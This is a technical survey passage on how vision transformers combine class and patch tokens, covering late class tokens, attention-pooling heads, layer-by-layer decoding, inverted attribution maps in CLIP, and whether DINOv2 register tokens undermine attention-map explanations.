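An ordinary class token may not do much in the early blocks. Raghu and colleagues compared the size of each token's existing vector with the size of what each layer added to it. In the first half of a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, the layers added relatively little to the class token and more to the patch tokens. In the second half, the pattern reversed. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) took an already trained ViT, left the class token out of blocks 1 to 11, and inserted it at block 12. The paper concluded that the class token gathers global information mostly at the last layer.

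Results from self-supervised training are less clear-cut. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, trained two versions of a large ViT with the DINOv2 method. One had a standard class token. In the other, the class token entered only after the patch blocks and had two layers of its own. The late class token lowered ImageNet accuracy from 85.3% to 84.0%. It also lowered the patch tokens' semantic segmentation score on the ADE20K benchmark from 45.7 to 43.5 mIoU. Semantic segmentation is the task of labelling every pixel with a class, and mIoU measures, from 0 to 100, how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones.

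Removing the early class token didn't help the patches, which suggests that it did more than interfere with them. The comparison was then repeated with an attention bias, which gives each attention head learned bias terms for its keys and values. Like register tokens, the bias is meant to prevent high-norm patch tokens. With this bias, the late class token lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 0.2 points and the ADE20K score by only 0.9, and it improved object detection from 46.0 to 46.8. Perhaps the early class token had stored information for the patches or passed it between them, and the attention bias took over part of that role. The results fit this explanation but don't establish it.

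### Separate weights for the two kinds of token

Marouani and colleagues proposed another remedy, keeping the class token in every block but giving it some weights of its own. The idea came from measuring the cosine similarity between the class token and the patch tokens before and after each operation in a block. Attention made the two kinds of token more alike, as expected when they exchange information, but the normalisation just before attention made them less alike again. After this normalisation, the similarity fell below zero in DINOv2 and DeiT-III, a ViT trained with labels, and to about zero in versions of DINOv2 with registers or an attention bias. Patch tokens stayed similar to one another throughout.

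Layer normalisation can separate the class token from patch tokens even though it treats every token the same way, because after rescaling a vector it multiplies each coordinate by a learned number and adds another. Suppose the rescaled class token is $(2, 1, 0)$ and a patch token is $(2, 0, 1)$, ignoring the condition that the coordinates average to zero. Their cosine similarity is 0.8, all from the first coordinate. If the learned multiplier shrinks that coordinate to a tenth, the vectors become $(0.2, 1, 0)$ and $(0.2, 0, 1)$, and the similarity drops to 0.04. Adding −0.5 to the other two coordinates takes it to −0.85. This separation requires only that the two kinds of token use different coordinates, and Marouani and colleagues found that they do so increasingly with depth.

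They reasoned that the network was using capacity on a separation that the designer could build in. In a DINOv2-style ViT-L with attention bias, they gave the class token and the patch tokens separate normalisation weights in every block. This increased the parameter count by 0.05% and added no computation. Average segmentation scores rose from 64.5 to 65.6 mIoU, and depth estimation error fell from 1.232 to 1.178. ImageNet accuracy fell slightly, from 85.4% to 85.1%.

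More separation did not always help. The best version also had separate query, key and value matrices in the first third of the blocks, which added 8% more parameters. It gained 2.2 mIoU on both ADE20K and Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, with ImageNet accuracy at 85.2%. Separate MLPs in those blocks added 22% more parameters, but segmentation scored 65.2, lower than with separate normalisation alone. Separate query, key and value matrices with shared normalisation did about as well as the unmodified network. Separating all the layers in the second half of the network instead brought segmentation back to 64.5. The benefit therefore can't be due to extra parameters alone, and it seems to depend on what happens just before attention in the early blocks.

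The gains were less reliable in other models. A ViT-B trained the same way improved from 38.3 to 38.5 on ADE20K and got slightly worse on another segmentation benchmark. With DeiT-III training, the Base model improved but the Large one did not. Marouani and colleagues suggest this is because DeiT-III has no loss on the patch tokens, whose quality declines over a long training run.

Changing how class and patch tokens interact altered the patch tokens enough to shift the segmentation score by two points, but ImageNet accuracy hardly changed. The class token could evidently extract about the same answer from quite different patch tokens.

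### Training with an attention-pooling head

Psomas, Kakogeorgiou and colleagues, in *Keep It SimPool*, trained networks with a simple attention-pooling head whose query depends on the image. The head averages the final patch tokens and multiplies the mean by a learned matrix to get the query. It computes the attention weights $\alpha_i$ in the usual way, but combines the patches with a power mean:

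$$y = \Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\, v_i^{\gamma}\Big)^{1/\gamma}$$

The values $v_i$ are the patch tokens themselves, shifted so that no coordinate is negative, and the powers apply to each coordinate separately. With $\gamma = 1$, the result is an ordinary weighted mean. The value used for transformers, $\gamma = 1.25$, moves the result slightly towards the maximum.

After 100 epochs on ImageNet, ViT-S reached 72.7% accuracy with a class token, 73.3% with average pooling and 74.3% with SimPool. Average pooling therefore gave more than a third of SimPool's gain over the class token. The class-token network needed five more blocks and about 9 million more parameters to beat SimPool. After 300 epochs, the gap had narrowed to 0.8 points, with the class token at 77.9% and SimPool at 78.7%, which suggests that part of SimPool's benefit was faster learning. A readout with class-token layers like those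 in *Going deeper with Image Transformers* reached 72.6% at 100 epochs, no better than the standard class token.

The two networks differed much more in their attention maps. Psomas and colleagues also trained ViT-S without labels, using DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, and used the trained networks to find the main object in photographs. DINO-seg does this from the readout's attention map. Replacing the class token with SimPool raised the share of Pascal VOC 2012 images in which it found the object from 31.0% to 56.2%. LOST, which uses the patch features instead, improved from 59.4% to 65.0%.

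The patch tokens of the class-token network thus contained most of the information about the object's location, even though the network's attention map was poor. This fits the earlier point that a class token's last attention map can miss much of what went into the answer. SimPool has only one round of attention, and its map shows each patch's weight in the final vector.

Networks with similar accuracy on ordinary photographs can also behave differently. On ImageNet-9, a set of images in nine broad classes, the supervised class-token network scored 92.0% and the SimPool network 92.9%. When the background was removed from the test images, the scores were 66.4% and 71.8%.

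### A new readout on a frozen network

All the experiments so far changed the network together with its readout. To see what a particular trained network already contains, one can freeze it and train an attention probe on its final patch tokens. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) compares many versions and proposes one with $M$ learned queries $u_1, \dots, u_M$, usually 32. Each query compares itself directly with the final patch tokens $h_i$:

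$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(u_j \cdot h_i)}{\sum_m \exp(u_j \cdot h_m)}, \qquad y_j = W_j \sum_i a_{ij}\, h_i$$

A linear classifier then receives all the $y_j$ joined into one vector. The standard linear probe receives only the class token, or the mean of the patch tokens if the model has no class token.

| Frozen network | Trained to | Standard probe | Attention probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL/2 | generate images by removing noise | 32.7% (mean) | 57.0% |
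| SimMIM ViT-B | fill in hidden patches | 51.5% | 65.1% |
| MAE ViT-B | fill in hidden patches | 67.7% | 75.6% |
| SigLIP ViT-L | match images with captions | 84.1% (mean) | 86.1% |
| CLIP ViT-L | match images with captions | 82.3% | 83.4% |
| AIMv2 ViT-L | predict the next token in a sequence | 84.8% (mean) | 85.9% |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | match class tokens and hidden patches | 85.2% | 85.6% |

The gains are largest for networks whose training didn't require a single vector describing the image. MAE, a masked autoencoder, is trained to reconstruct individual patches. The network contains much of the information about an image's class, but the class token doesn't collect it. The attention probe's gain shrinks as the network grows, from 17.2 points for the Small MAE to 7.9 for Base and 3.3 for Large. The choice of readout can also reverse a ranking. With the standard probe, the Base MAE scores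 67.7% and BYOL, a convolutional network trained without labels, scores 74.3%, but with the attention probe the MAE is slightly ahead, at 75.6% to 75.1%.

For the Base MAE, a classifier on the mean of the patch tokens reached 66.7% accuracy. Replacing the mean with a weighted mean from a single learned query, and changing nothing else, raised this to 71.7%. That query has only 768 parameters, so the five-point gain comes from weighting the patches unequally rather than from the extra parameters. In a further test, replacing the attention weights of one query at a time with equal weights reduced accuracy most for the queries that had concentrated on the object.

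Gains of about one percentage point need more caution. Applying a learned matrix to the patch tokens before averaging them raised accuracy from 66.7% to 68.0%. But the classifier's output was still a linear function of the mean patch token, which the original linear classifier could also have represented, so the gain must have come from how the probe trained. The attention probe also contains such a matrix, so CLIP's gain of 1.1 points and DINOv2's gain of 0.4 could have the same source.

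SigLIP's gain of 2.0 points may instead come from the new probe restoring the kind of readout its patch tokens were trained for. SigLIP was built to use an attention-pooling head, but its standard probe received a plain mean. The gain therefore doesn't show that SigLIP's own head misses anything.

CLIP's answer can still be found in its final patch tokens. The loss never acts on them, yet a readout restricted to them was at least as accurate as one on the class token. Raghu and colleagues found that single patch tokens from a class-token ViT are poor classifiers, but their probe had to work from one token anywhere in the image, including the background, while the attention probe can select and combine the useful tokens. Both results are possible if the patches together contain the evidence but few of them contain all of it.

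### Training with and without a causal mask

The same design can isolate the effect of bidirectional attention, provided that the readout doesn't put one side at a disadvantage. Average pooling would. With a causal mask, the token of patch $i$ can draw on the first $i$ patches at most, so the share of the image available to a final patch token is on average

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{i}{N} = \frac{N+1}{2N}$$

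or just over half when $N = 196$. The top-left token would contribute as much to the mean as any other while containing nothing but its own 16 by 16 pixels. If average pooling did worse with the mask, part of the loss would be due to the readout.

Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by putting the class token at the end of the sequence, where the mask lowered accuracy by only one to three points. AIMv2's results in the probing table are weaker evidence. It was trained to predict the next token, and its features are about as good as DINOv2's. But the two models also differ in training data and prediction targets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attention mask.

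The small losses in Wang and colleagues' experiment also don't show how an ordinary ViT works. Their masked networks trained under the restriction from the beginning, so they could develop other ways of combining patches. An ordinary ViT, trained with every path open, may depend heavily on the connections that were masked in theirs.

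## What can be decoded from class and patch tokens, layer by layer

Decoding a trained network's tokens layer by layer can show where the class becomes readable. Researchers do this in language models with the logit lens, which applies a model's final output matrix to hidden vectors from earlier layers. *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2023) was the first systematic use of this approach on vision transformers.

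### Most patches end up with the image's label

Let $E$ be the classifier's weight matrix, with one row per class. For token $i$ after block $b$, the product $E x_i^b$ gives one logit per class. If $k$ of the $|C|$ classes get a higher logit than the correct one, the token's class identifiability is

$$r = 1 - \frac{k}{|C|}$$

With 1,000 classes, a token scores 0.99 even if ten wrong classes rank above the right one, so Vilas and colleagues also report the identifiability rate, the share of patch tokens whose score is exactly 1. Guessing would give a rate of about 0.1%. They used five validation images per class from ImageNet-S, which marks the pixels that belong to the object.

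| Network | Final patch tokens with the correct class on top | Images with at least one such patch | Network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 60.7% | 95.6% | 81.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 67.0% | 97.5% | 85.7% |
| ViT-L/16 | 72.6% | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| ViT-B/16, average-pooled | 52.1% | 98.5% | 84.1% |

Decoding works even in the first three networks, which classify from the class token and so have a training loss that doesn't depend on the final patch tokens. Decoding probably works there because the last block applies the same weights to every token, so the weights that write the answer into the class token write something similar into the patch tokens.

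The average-pooled network has the lowest rate, which counts against the expectation, supported by Raghu and colleagues' trained probes, that average pooling spreads the label over more of the image. But Vilas and colleagues included this network as one of seven variants without a matched counterpart, so its training may differ in other ways. Their criterion is also strict, because a patch can raise the average logit of the correct class without ranking that class first. A trained probe can also decode information that the network's own classifier doesn't.

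In all seven variants, the mean score rose from block to block for both the class token and the patch tokens, with more variation among the patches. The class became identifiable in object patches earlier than in background patches. By the last block of ViT-B/32, it could be identified from 71.9% of object patches and 56.2% of background patches.

The background patches might have copied the label from the object, or the background itself might have suggested the class, as water suggests a boat. Vilas and colleagues tested both explanations. Removing the object patches from the input lowered the rate for background patches from 56.2% to 38.7%, and removing the background patches lowered the rate for object patches from 71.9% to 44.7%. Both explanations are therefore partly right, and a background patch labelled "gondola" may have received no information from the object patches.

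When Vilas and colleagues zeroed the attention from each patch to all other patches in ViT-B/32, the rate fell from 60.7% to 0.12%, which is about chance. This is a drastic intervention on a network trained with those connections, so we can't infer from the drop alone what the patches normally exchange. Cutting the attention between the patches and the class token, however, left the rate unchanged, so the label on the patches evidently doesn't come from the class token.

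### Attention layers and MLPs write the class differently

A layer's output weights can also be decoded, not just its tokens. Each hidden unit in an MLP has input weights that determine what activates it and an output vector that it adds to the residual stream when active. Multiplying the output vector by $E$ shows which classes the unit promotes. In block 11 of ViT-B/32, one unit promotes racket, tennis ball, ping-pong ball, volleyball and croquet ball, and another promotes several kinds of spider.

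Such class-specific output vectors appear mainly in the deeper blocks, and those in the MLPs match single classes more closely than those in the attention layers. However, attention promotes the correct class in more patches and from earlier blocks. Its output usually mixes many weaker contributions. In most of the networks, over 70% of the attention layers' final predictions differed from those of all five of their most active vectors. In the second-to-last MLP, 50% to 70% of predictions matched that of one of its five most active vectors.

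Vilas and colleagues then checked whether these MLP units matter for accuracy. The most active units of the second-to-last MLPs favoured the correct class significantly more often in correctly classified images than in misclassified ones. This correlation links the decoded vectors to correct classification but doesn't show that they cause it.

The average-pooled network differed from the others on nearly all of these measures. Few of its output vectors resembled a single class, and Vilas and colleagues suggest that it spreads each class over many vectors. The MLP in its last block influenced its patch tokens the most, rather than the MLP one block earlier, which makes sense because its readout uses the final patch tokens.

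### In CLIP the class token overtakes the patches late

The class token can also be decoded at every layer. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) uses this method to record the first layer at which the correct class becomes the class token's top prediction. A trained probe might find the class at an earlier layer, because it doesn't need the information to be in the form that the final classifier expects.

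Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, trained such probes separately for each layer of CLIP ViT-L/14, using ImageNet labels. They compared the class token with the average of the normal patch tokens, which excludes the high-norm patch tokens and the patches that take over their role when the originals are masked. The class token gave lower accuracy than this average in the middle layers and higher accuracy only in the final layers.

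This means that halfway through CLIP, the patches together contain class information that the class token does not yet contain. That agrees with the training experiments, in which a class token inserted at block 11 or 12 did as well as one present from the start. It doesn't mean that single patches beat the class token, because the average pools evidence from the whole image.

### When the object scores lowest

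Both kinds of evidence so far suggest that class information forms in the patch tokens and that the class token collects it late. However, *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) tested dozens of networks and found that a map of decoded patches often fails to show where the network detects the object. Such a map can look convincing, as with Joseph's image of a cat in a toilet, where most cat patches decoded as "cat".

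They decode every patch and keep one number from each, its score $S$ for the correct class. For a classifier, $S$ is the logit. For a model like CLIP, it is the cosine similarity between the projected patch and the caption "a photo of a" followed by the class name. Given a mask $M$ of the object, they compare the average scores inside and outside it:

$$S_{\text{obj}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{j \in M} S_j, \qquad S_{\text{bg}} = \frac{1}{|M^c|}\sum_{j \notin M} S_j$$

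A map is aligned if $S_{\text{obj}} - S_{\text{bg}}$ is positive and inverted if it is negative. The alignment fraction $A$ is the share of images with an aligned map. Schaffer and colleagues call a model aligned if $A$ is at least two thirds, inverted if it is below one third, and unexplainable in between. They computed $A$ over all of PartImageNet++, a dataset with object masks for ImageNet classes. Where the loss doesn't act on the final patch tokens, they decoded the tokens from the layer before.

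| Network | Training | Alignment fraction $A$ |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | class labels | 98.4% |
| DeiT-B/16 | class labels | 92.2% |
| DINOv2-L/14 | self-supervised, classifier added later | 63.5% |
| DINOv2-L/14 with registers | self-supervised, classifier added later | 41.1% |
| ViT-B/16 (SAM) | class labels, sharpness-aware minimisation | 6.4% |
| DeiT-S/16 | class labels | 1.4% |
| SigLIP-B/32 with a class token | image–caption pairs, sigmoid loss | 22.5% |
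| CLIP-L/14 | image–caption pairs | 4.3% |
| CLIP-B/16 | image–caption pairs | 2.0% |

Of the 25 classifiers tested, 19 were aligned, two were in between and four were inverted. Inverted classifiers can still be accurate. DeiT-S/16, which is inverted, got 90.6% of the PartImageNet++ images right, compared with 88.3% for the aligned ViT-S/16. Differences in vector length don't explain the inversion, because replacing DeiT-S/16's logits with cosine similarities changed $A$ only from 1.4% to 1.3%. In this network, patches on an elephant point further away from the "elephant" weights than patches on the grass do.

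All 41 contrastive models they tested were inverted. The 29 OpenCLIP checkpoints among them varied in size, amount of data and length of training, and had $A$ between 2.0% and 13.8%. For a given architecture, more data and longer training mostly made the inversion stronger.

CLIP's loss could have caused the inversion, because its softmax makes all the captions in a batch compete for each image. SigLIP's sigmoid loss judges each pair separately, but the released SigLIP models have no class token, so there is no class-token projection to apply to a patch. Schaffer and colleagues therefore trained their own SigLIP, for which they kept OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 with its class token and changed the loss. Its $A$ was 22.5%, so the softmax isn't necessary for inversion. An OpenCLIP model of the same size, trained on the same 400 million pairs for about as long, had an $A$ of 5.7%. The sigmoid loss may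 weaken the effect, though one run of each is weak evidence. The experiment also doesn't show whether the released SigLIP models, with their attention-pooling heads, have inverted maps.

$A$ records only the sign of the difference in each image, so a value near 50% could mean either that the object and background score about the same or that clearly aligned images cancel out clearly inverted ones. The second explanation partly applies to DINOv2-L/14. In its second-to-last layer, images of animals had inverted maps, while other images showed no clear direction. In the last layer, the animal images showed no clear direction and the others were aligned.

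The alignment fraction $A$ also differs from Vilas and colleagues' identifiability, because it compares one class's similarity across patches rather than ranking all the classes within one patch. Suppose a cat patch has a similarity of 0.20 to "cat" and 0.15 to "truck", and a background patch has 0.25 and 0.24. The map for "cat" is inverted because the background patch has the higher similarity, yet the cat patch still ranks "cat" above "truck", and by a wider margin than the background patch does.

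### The same data, a different seed

The released models differ in too many ways for anyone to tell from them what causes inversion, so Schaffer and colleagues built a synthetic task. Each image was 20 by 20 pixels of random noise with an 8 by 8 object at a random position, and the background contained no information about the class. They trained small 12-block ViTs on it, some as classifiers and some contrastively, with three random seeds for each of 147 settings.

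The most important setting was how much the object's pixels varied compared with the background's. Classifiers tended to produce aligned maps when the background varied much more and inverted maps when the object did, with no clear tendency when the two varied about equally. Contrastive models tended to produce inverted maps at both extremes and aligned maps near equality. Schaffer and colleagues offer no mechanism for this pattern, but it shows that changing the data can reverse a map even when the architecture and loss stay fixed.

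In one contrastive setting, three runs that differed only in their random seed ended in the three different regimes, although models trained on the same task performed about equally well. The released DeiT-B is aligned and the released DeiT-S is inverted, but with one checkpoint of each, we can't tell whether size or the seed explains the difference. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for why 41 out of 41 contrastive models were inverted.

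### One answer, three maps

Schaffer and colleagues also proved that a network can be optimal with any of the three kinds of map. In their toy task, an image is a row of $N$ numbers. One position holds an object, whose value follows a normal distribution that depends on its class, and the rest hold background noise. For each class $i$ and position $n$, let $q_{i,n}$ measure how much better class $i$ explains the value there than background does. Since the object could be anywhere, the best possible classifier adds this evidence over all positions and uses the logit

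$$\log v_i + \beta_i, \qquad v_i = \sum_{n=1}^{N} q_{i,n}$$

where $\beta_i$ is a constant for each class.

A transformer with a single block can compute this exactly. Its embedding turns patch $n$ into the vector $(1, q_{1,n}, \dots, q_{K,n})$, with one coordinate for each of the $K$ classes after the initial 1, while the class token starts as $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$. The queries and keys use only the first coordinate, which is 1 for every token, so every token attends equally to all $N+1$ tokens. The value matrix multiplies vectors by $(N+1)\alpha$, where we can choose $\alpha$ freely. Attention therefore adds $\alpha$ times the sum of all the token vectors to each token.

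In coordinate $i$, the class token started at 0 and now holds $\alpha v_i$. The classifier divides by $\alpha$, takes the logarithm and adds $\beta_i$, which gives the optimal logit. The factor $\alpha$ has cancelled. A patch token, however, still has its own evidence in the residual stream, so it holds $q_{i,n} + \alpha v_i$. Applying the same classifier to it gives

$$S_n = \log\Big(\frac{q_{i,n}}{\alpha} + v_i\Big) + \beta_i$$

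and here $\alpha$ does not cancel. Take three patches with evidence 6 for the object and 1 for each of two background patches, so that $v_i = 8$, and let $\beta_i = 0$:

| $\alpha$ | Class token | Object patch | Each background patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.08 | 2.64 | 2.20 |
| −1 | 2.08 | 0.69 | 1.95 |
| 100 | 2.08 | 2.09 | 2.08 |

When $\alpha$ is negative, attention flips the sign of the evidence it delivers to the class token, and the classifier flips it back. The patch's own copy of the evidence keeps its original sign, so the classifier treats it as evidence against the class. When $\alpha$ is very large, the shared sum is much larger than each patch's own evidence, and the map becomes nearly uniform.

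Theorem 1 generalizes this. The map is aligned on average for every $\alpha > 0$ and inverted on average for every $\alpha \le -1$, and the difference vanishes in every image as $|\alpha|$ grows without limit. The class token's logits are the same for all these values of $\alpha$, so no loss computed from them can favour one map over another. The theorem excludes values between −1 and 0 because the logarithm's argument could be negative. Without the logarithm, the classifier is linear like a real ViT's, and every nonzero $\alpha$ works. This linear classifier still picks the best class, but its probabilities are no longer exact.

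The same arithmetic shows that average pooling doesn't prevent inversion. If we drop the class token and the logarithm and let attention add $\alpha v_i$ to the three patches as before, then with $\alpha = -1$ the patches hold −2, −7 and −7, with a mean of −16/3. To get the correct output of 8, the classifier has to multiply by −1.5, and the patch scores become 3, 10.5 and 10.5. With $\alpha = 0$ the patches hold 6, 1 and 1, the classifier multiplies by 3, and the scores are 18, 3 and 3. Both sets of scores average 8, the correct output, but average pooling doesn't determine which patches score highest.

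The theorem shows what is possible but doesn't predict which map a real network will have. It covers only one block, one-dimensional images and a single object patch, and it requires more embedding coordinates than classes, a condition many real ViTs don't meet. The patch tokens it decodes also don't affect the loss. To test whether this matters, Schaffer and colleagues also decoded the last layer of the real networks. ViT-B/16 went from 98.4% to 93.8% and CLIP-B/16 from 2.0% to 14.3%, and every network they compared kept the same classification at both layers.

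### Is an inverted map a defect?

Many researchers treat CLIP's inverted maps as a fault to fix. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Visual Explanations for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, noticed the inversion in both the convolutional and transformer versions of CLIP and attributed it to pooling. They froze CLIP's image encoder and trained new linear projections on its patch tokens with different kinds of pooling. Average pooling and attention pooling produced inverted maps, but max pooling did not. They argue that averaging shifts features from the object to the background.

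A year later the same group, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), attributed the problem to attention in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*. They argue that because CLIP isn't trained on individual patches' outputs, its queries and keys learn to connect regions with different content, which mixes background information into object patches. They replaced the usual query-key comparison with a comparison between the patches' value vectors, so that each patch attends mostly to patches like itself. They measured the average score on the object minus the average on the background, on a scale from −100 to 100. For CLIP ViT-B/16 on the PASCAL Context dataset, changing only the last attention layer raised this difference from −16.7 to 29.1. The full method, which also skips the MLPs, reached 34.3.

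On the same dataset, the repaired maps reached 29.3 mIoU in semantic segmentation without any training, compared with 22.4 for the method of Zhou and colleagues. *Fine-grained CLIP fine-tuning with self-annotated region alignment* (2026) also attributes the poor match between patch features and local content to a loss that optimises only the class token.

Missing supervision can't be the whole explanation, though, because ViT-B/16 also classifies from its class token alone, with no labels for individual patches, and its maps are aligned in 98.4% of images. The 2022 experiment fits Schaffer and colleagues' account at least as well. Changing only the pooling and the new projections flipped the map, while the patch tokens stayed frozen. Inversion in that experiment therefore depended on how the projection related to the patch tokens, which still encoded the object.

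Li and colleagues also tried an even simpler repair, and the result supports this. They reversed the map, giving the lowest-scoring patches the highest values. For CLIP ViT-B/16 on PASCAL VOC 2012, this raised the overlap with the true object from 17.4 to 37.4 mIoU without changing the model. Some later work relies on the reversal. *AnchorPrune* (Oh and Kim, 2026) chooses which CLIP patches to pass on to a language model, and ranks them by negated similarity to the user's instruction.

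Someone who wants to find objects with CLIP should repair or reverse the map. There is less reason to repair it when explaining CLIP's answer, because a map made with altered attention describes a computation that CLIP doesn't perform.

### A label the network cannot use

Successfully decoding a class from a token, like successfully probing for it, shows that the class is present in a readable form, but not that the network uses it. The clearest example is ViT-B/32, where six in ten final patch tokens decode to the correct class even though the architecture prevents them from affecting the prediction. In at least 14% of the images, at least one patch token decoded to the correct class when the network's prediction was wrong.

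Vilas and colleagues tried to measure more directly which patch information the model uses. They decoded the class token after each block and calculated how much the loss would fall if the class token attended more to each patch. They then deleted patches from the input, starting with those this measure rated least important. ViT-B/32 kept its accuracy with up to 60% of the patches removed. Ranking the patches by the scores of trained linear probes did not significantly predict which ones mattered, even though the probes decoded the class more accurately in some layers.

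They take this as an advantage of the network's own classifier over trained probes, but the two rankings also differ in what they measure. The first uses gradients, which measure a patch's effect on the class token, while the second uses only the patch's content. The probes' failure is therefore a reason to be cautious about ranking patches by content, whichever classifier is used. To find out which patches the network's answer depends on, researchers need to intervene, for example by deleting a token or replacing it with one from another image.

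## What the class token attends to, and where attention goes when there is none

Replacing tokens one at a time takes many runs of the network, so researchers often look at its attention weights instead. They average the class token's attention over the heads in the last block and lay the weights over the image as a heat map. In DINO these maps pick out the main object well, which helped make them a popular way to trace a prediction back to image regions.

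The maps seem to explain the output because of the patch integration assumption, that the final class token is a weighted average of the final patch features. In fact the last attention layer leaves the class token with a sum of four parts. Treating the heads as one for simplicity,

$$z' = z + \sum_{i \in \text{patches}} a_i u_i + \sum_{j \in \text{registers}} a_j u_j + a_0 u_0$$

Here $z$ is the class token as it enters the block, which the residual connection carries around the attention layer. Each $u$ is a token's value vector after multiplication by the matrix that combines the heads. The weight $a_0$ is the class token's attention to itself. The heat map shows only the weights $a_i$.

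So the map is a good guide only if the patches' part dominates the sum and each $u_i$ still describes its own square of the image. The lengths of the value vectors matter too. A patch with a weight of 0.5 and a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.05, while a patch with a weight of 0.05 and a value vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.1. The second patch contributes twice as much, even though the first looks ten times brighter on the map.

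### Larger DINOv2 models read their registers

Lappe and Giese tested the assumption on the four published DINOv2 models with register tokens: Small (21 million parameters), Base (86 million), Large (300 million) and Giant (1.1 billion). For each photograph in the validation set of COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, they added up the last layer's attention from the class token to the patches and, separately, to the registers. Small and Base attended mainly to the patches, while Large and Giant attended more to the registers. In Giant, the share of attention going to patches ranged from almost none to most of it, depending on the image.

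Registers can receive heavy attention and still add little to the class token, because their values could be short or could repeat what the patches supply. Lappe and Giese therefore recomputed the last attention layer twice, once with the class token's attention to registers set to zero and once with its attention to patches set to zero. They compared each partial output with the full one, leaving out the skip connection, using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Raghu and colleagues had applied to patch tokens. A value of 1 means that both outputs place the same images close together and the same images far apart.

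In Small and Base, the patch-only output matched the full output almost perfectly. The match got worse with size, and in Giant the register-only output was the closer one. We can see what this means for attention maps by writing the outputs for all images as the rows of a matrix $X = X_p + X_r$, where $X_p$ is the patches' part and $X_r$ the registers' part. The table of dot products between images, which CKA compares, is then

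$$XX^\top = X_pX_p^\top + X_rX_r^\top + X_pX_r^\top + X_rX_p^\top$$

A map over the patches helps explain only $X_p$. In Giant, $X_pX_p^\top$ looks quite different from the full table, so the map explains little about how the network arranges images.

Lappe and Giese also trained a classifier on the full outputs, with one image from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and tested it on the partial outputs. In the Large and Giant models, it did poorly when given only the patches' part. They infer that the class information doesn't come from the patch features. The test can't quite establish that, because the classifier wasn't trained on patch-only outputs and would miss any class information that the patches supply in a different form.

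For one image in the Giant model, the attention map looks clean, but the cosine similarity between the patches' contribution and the full output is −0.0092. The similarity is not this close to zero for every image. If the full output is simply $p + r$, where $p$ comes from the patches and $r$ from the registers, a similarity of zero requires $p \cdot r = -\lVert p \rVert^2$, which means that the component of $r$ along $p$ cancels $p$.

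Register tokens can contain information about the image, though earlier work had cast doubt on this. In Giant, the register with the largest norm has an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between different images, but a few huge coordinates account for nearly all of that similarity. Lappe and Giese found that the normalisation before the last attention layer scales these coordinates down, so the layer can use what differs between images.

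### An answer that is almost complete before the last block

In the original DINOv2 models, which have no registers, the skip connection can play a similar role. Lappe and Giese compared the length of the skip part $z$ with that of the patches' part. Both were substantial in the three smaller models, but the skip part was far longer in Giant.

In the three smaller models, the cosine similarity between the class token after each block and its final version was low until the last block, then jumped. In Giant, the similarity rose smoothly. The class token was already very close to its final state one block before the end, and the last attention layer made only small corrections.

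Length is a rough measure of influence, because a long skip part might be mostly a constant shared by every image. CKA removes such constants when it centers the tables, and it supported the same conclusion, since in the larger models the patches' part alone didn't reproduce the arrangement of the full output. Information about the image always enters the class token through attention, so it must have entered in earlier blocks, which the usual map doesn't show.

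This may also help explain why the training experiments gave different results for late class tokens. Adding the class token late did not hurt DeiT-Small, but it lowered the accuracy of a large ViT trained with the DINOv2 method. A late token can do more harm to a network that would otherwise start assembling its answer early. But the two networks also had different training objectives, so size may not be the reason.

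Lappe and Giese recommend building vision transformers without registers or a class token in the hidden layers if people are to interpret their attention maps. They recognise that patch tokens might then take over the storage role, and suggest penalising them during training to prevent this. They did not train such a model. SigLIP and the two-stage design in *Going deeper with Image Transformers* already meet the recommendation.

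An attention-pooling head fixes one part of the problem. Its query is constant and no skip connection adds an earlier version of the output, so all the head's information about the image comes from a weighted average of final patch values. Baniecki and colleagues therefore use the head's weights in place of class-token attention when they explain SigLIP 2. They also have to combine those weights with a matrix that tracks how the earlier layers mixed the patches, because a final patch token may contain information from anywhere in the image.

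### How training changes what the class token reads

All the DINOv2 models have a loss on the class token, whereas a masked autoencoder (MAE) learns only to reconstruct the pixels of hidden patches. *Beyond [cls]* (Przewięźlikowski, Balestriero and colleagues, 2024) compared attention in four ViT-B/16 models with a class token, one trained as an MAE and the others with DINO, MoCo-v3 and iBOT. The last three methods train the class token to give similar vectors for different views of the same image.

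To measure how evenly the class token spreads its attention over the patches, they rescaled its patch weights to sum to one and computed the entropy

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} a'_i \ln a'_i$$

An even spread over 196 patches gives the maximum entropy, $\ln 196 \approx 5.28$. An entropy of $H$ is equivalent to an even spread over $e^H$ patches. Over the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the MAE's entropy stayed close to the maximum in every block, while the other networks' entropy fell in the deeper blocks. Averaged over all blocks, the MAE had an entropy of 5.03, equivalent to an even spread over about 153 patches. DINO had 4.70, or about 110 patches. Two other masked-image models, SimMIM and BEiT-v2, fell in between.

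The MAE's class token also gave 40% to 50% of its attention to itself. High self-attention alone doesn't make the token a bad summary of the image. When Przewięźlikowski and colleagues fine-tuned the MAE to classify images from its class token, the token's attention to itself rose further, but the rest of its attention became more selective. In contrast to its class token, the MAE's patch tokens attended to fewer patches than the other networks' patch tokens did.

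These measurements don't show whether the even spread explains why the MAE's class token is a poor summary. To test this, Przewięźlikowski and colleagues froze the MAE, averaged its final patch tokens with weights from several sources, and trained a linear classifier on each average.

| Source of the weights | Entropy of the weights | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MAE's class token, mean of all heads | 5.14 | 67.8% |
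| MAE's class token, most selective head | 4.77 | 66.3% |
| MAE's central patch | 4.70 | 65.2% |
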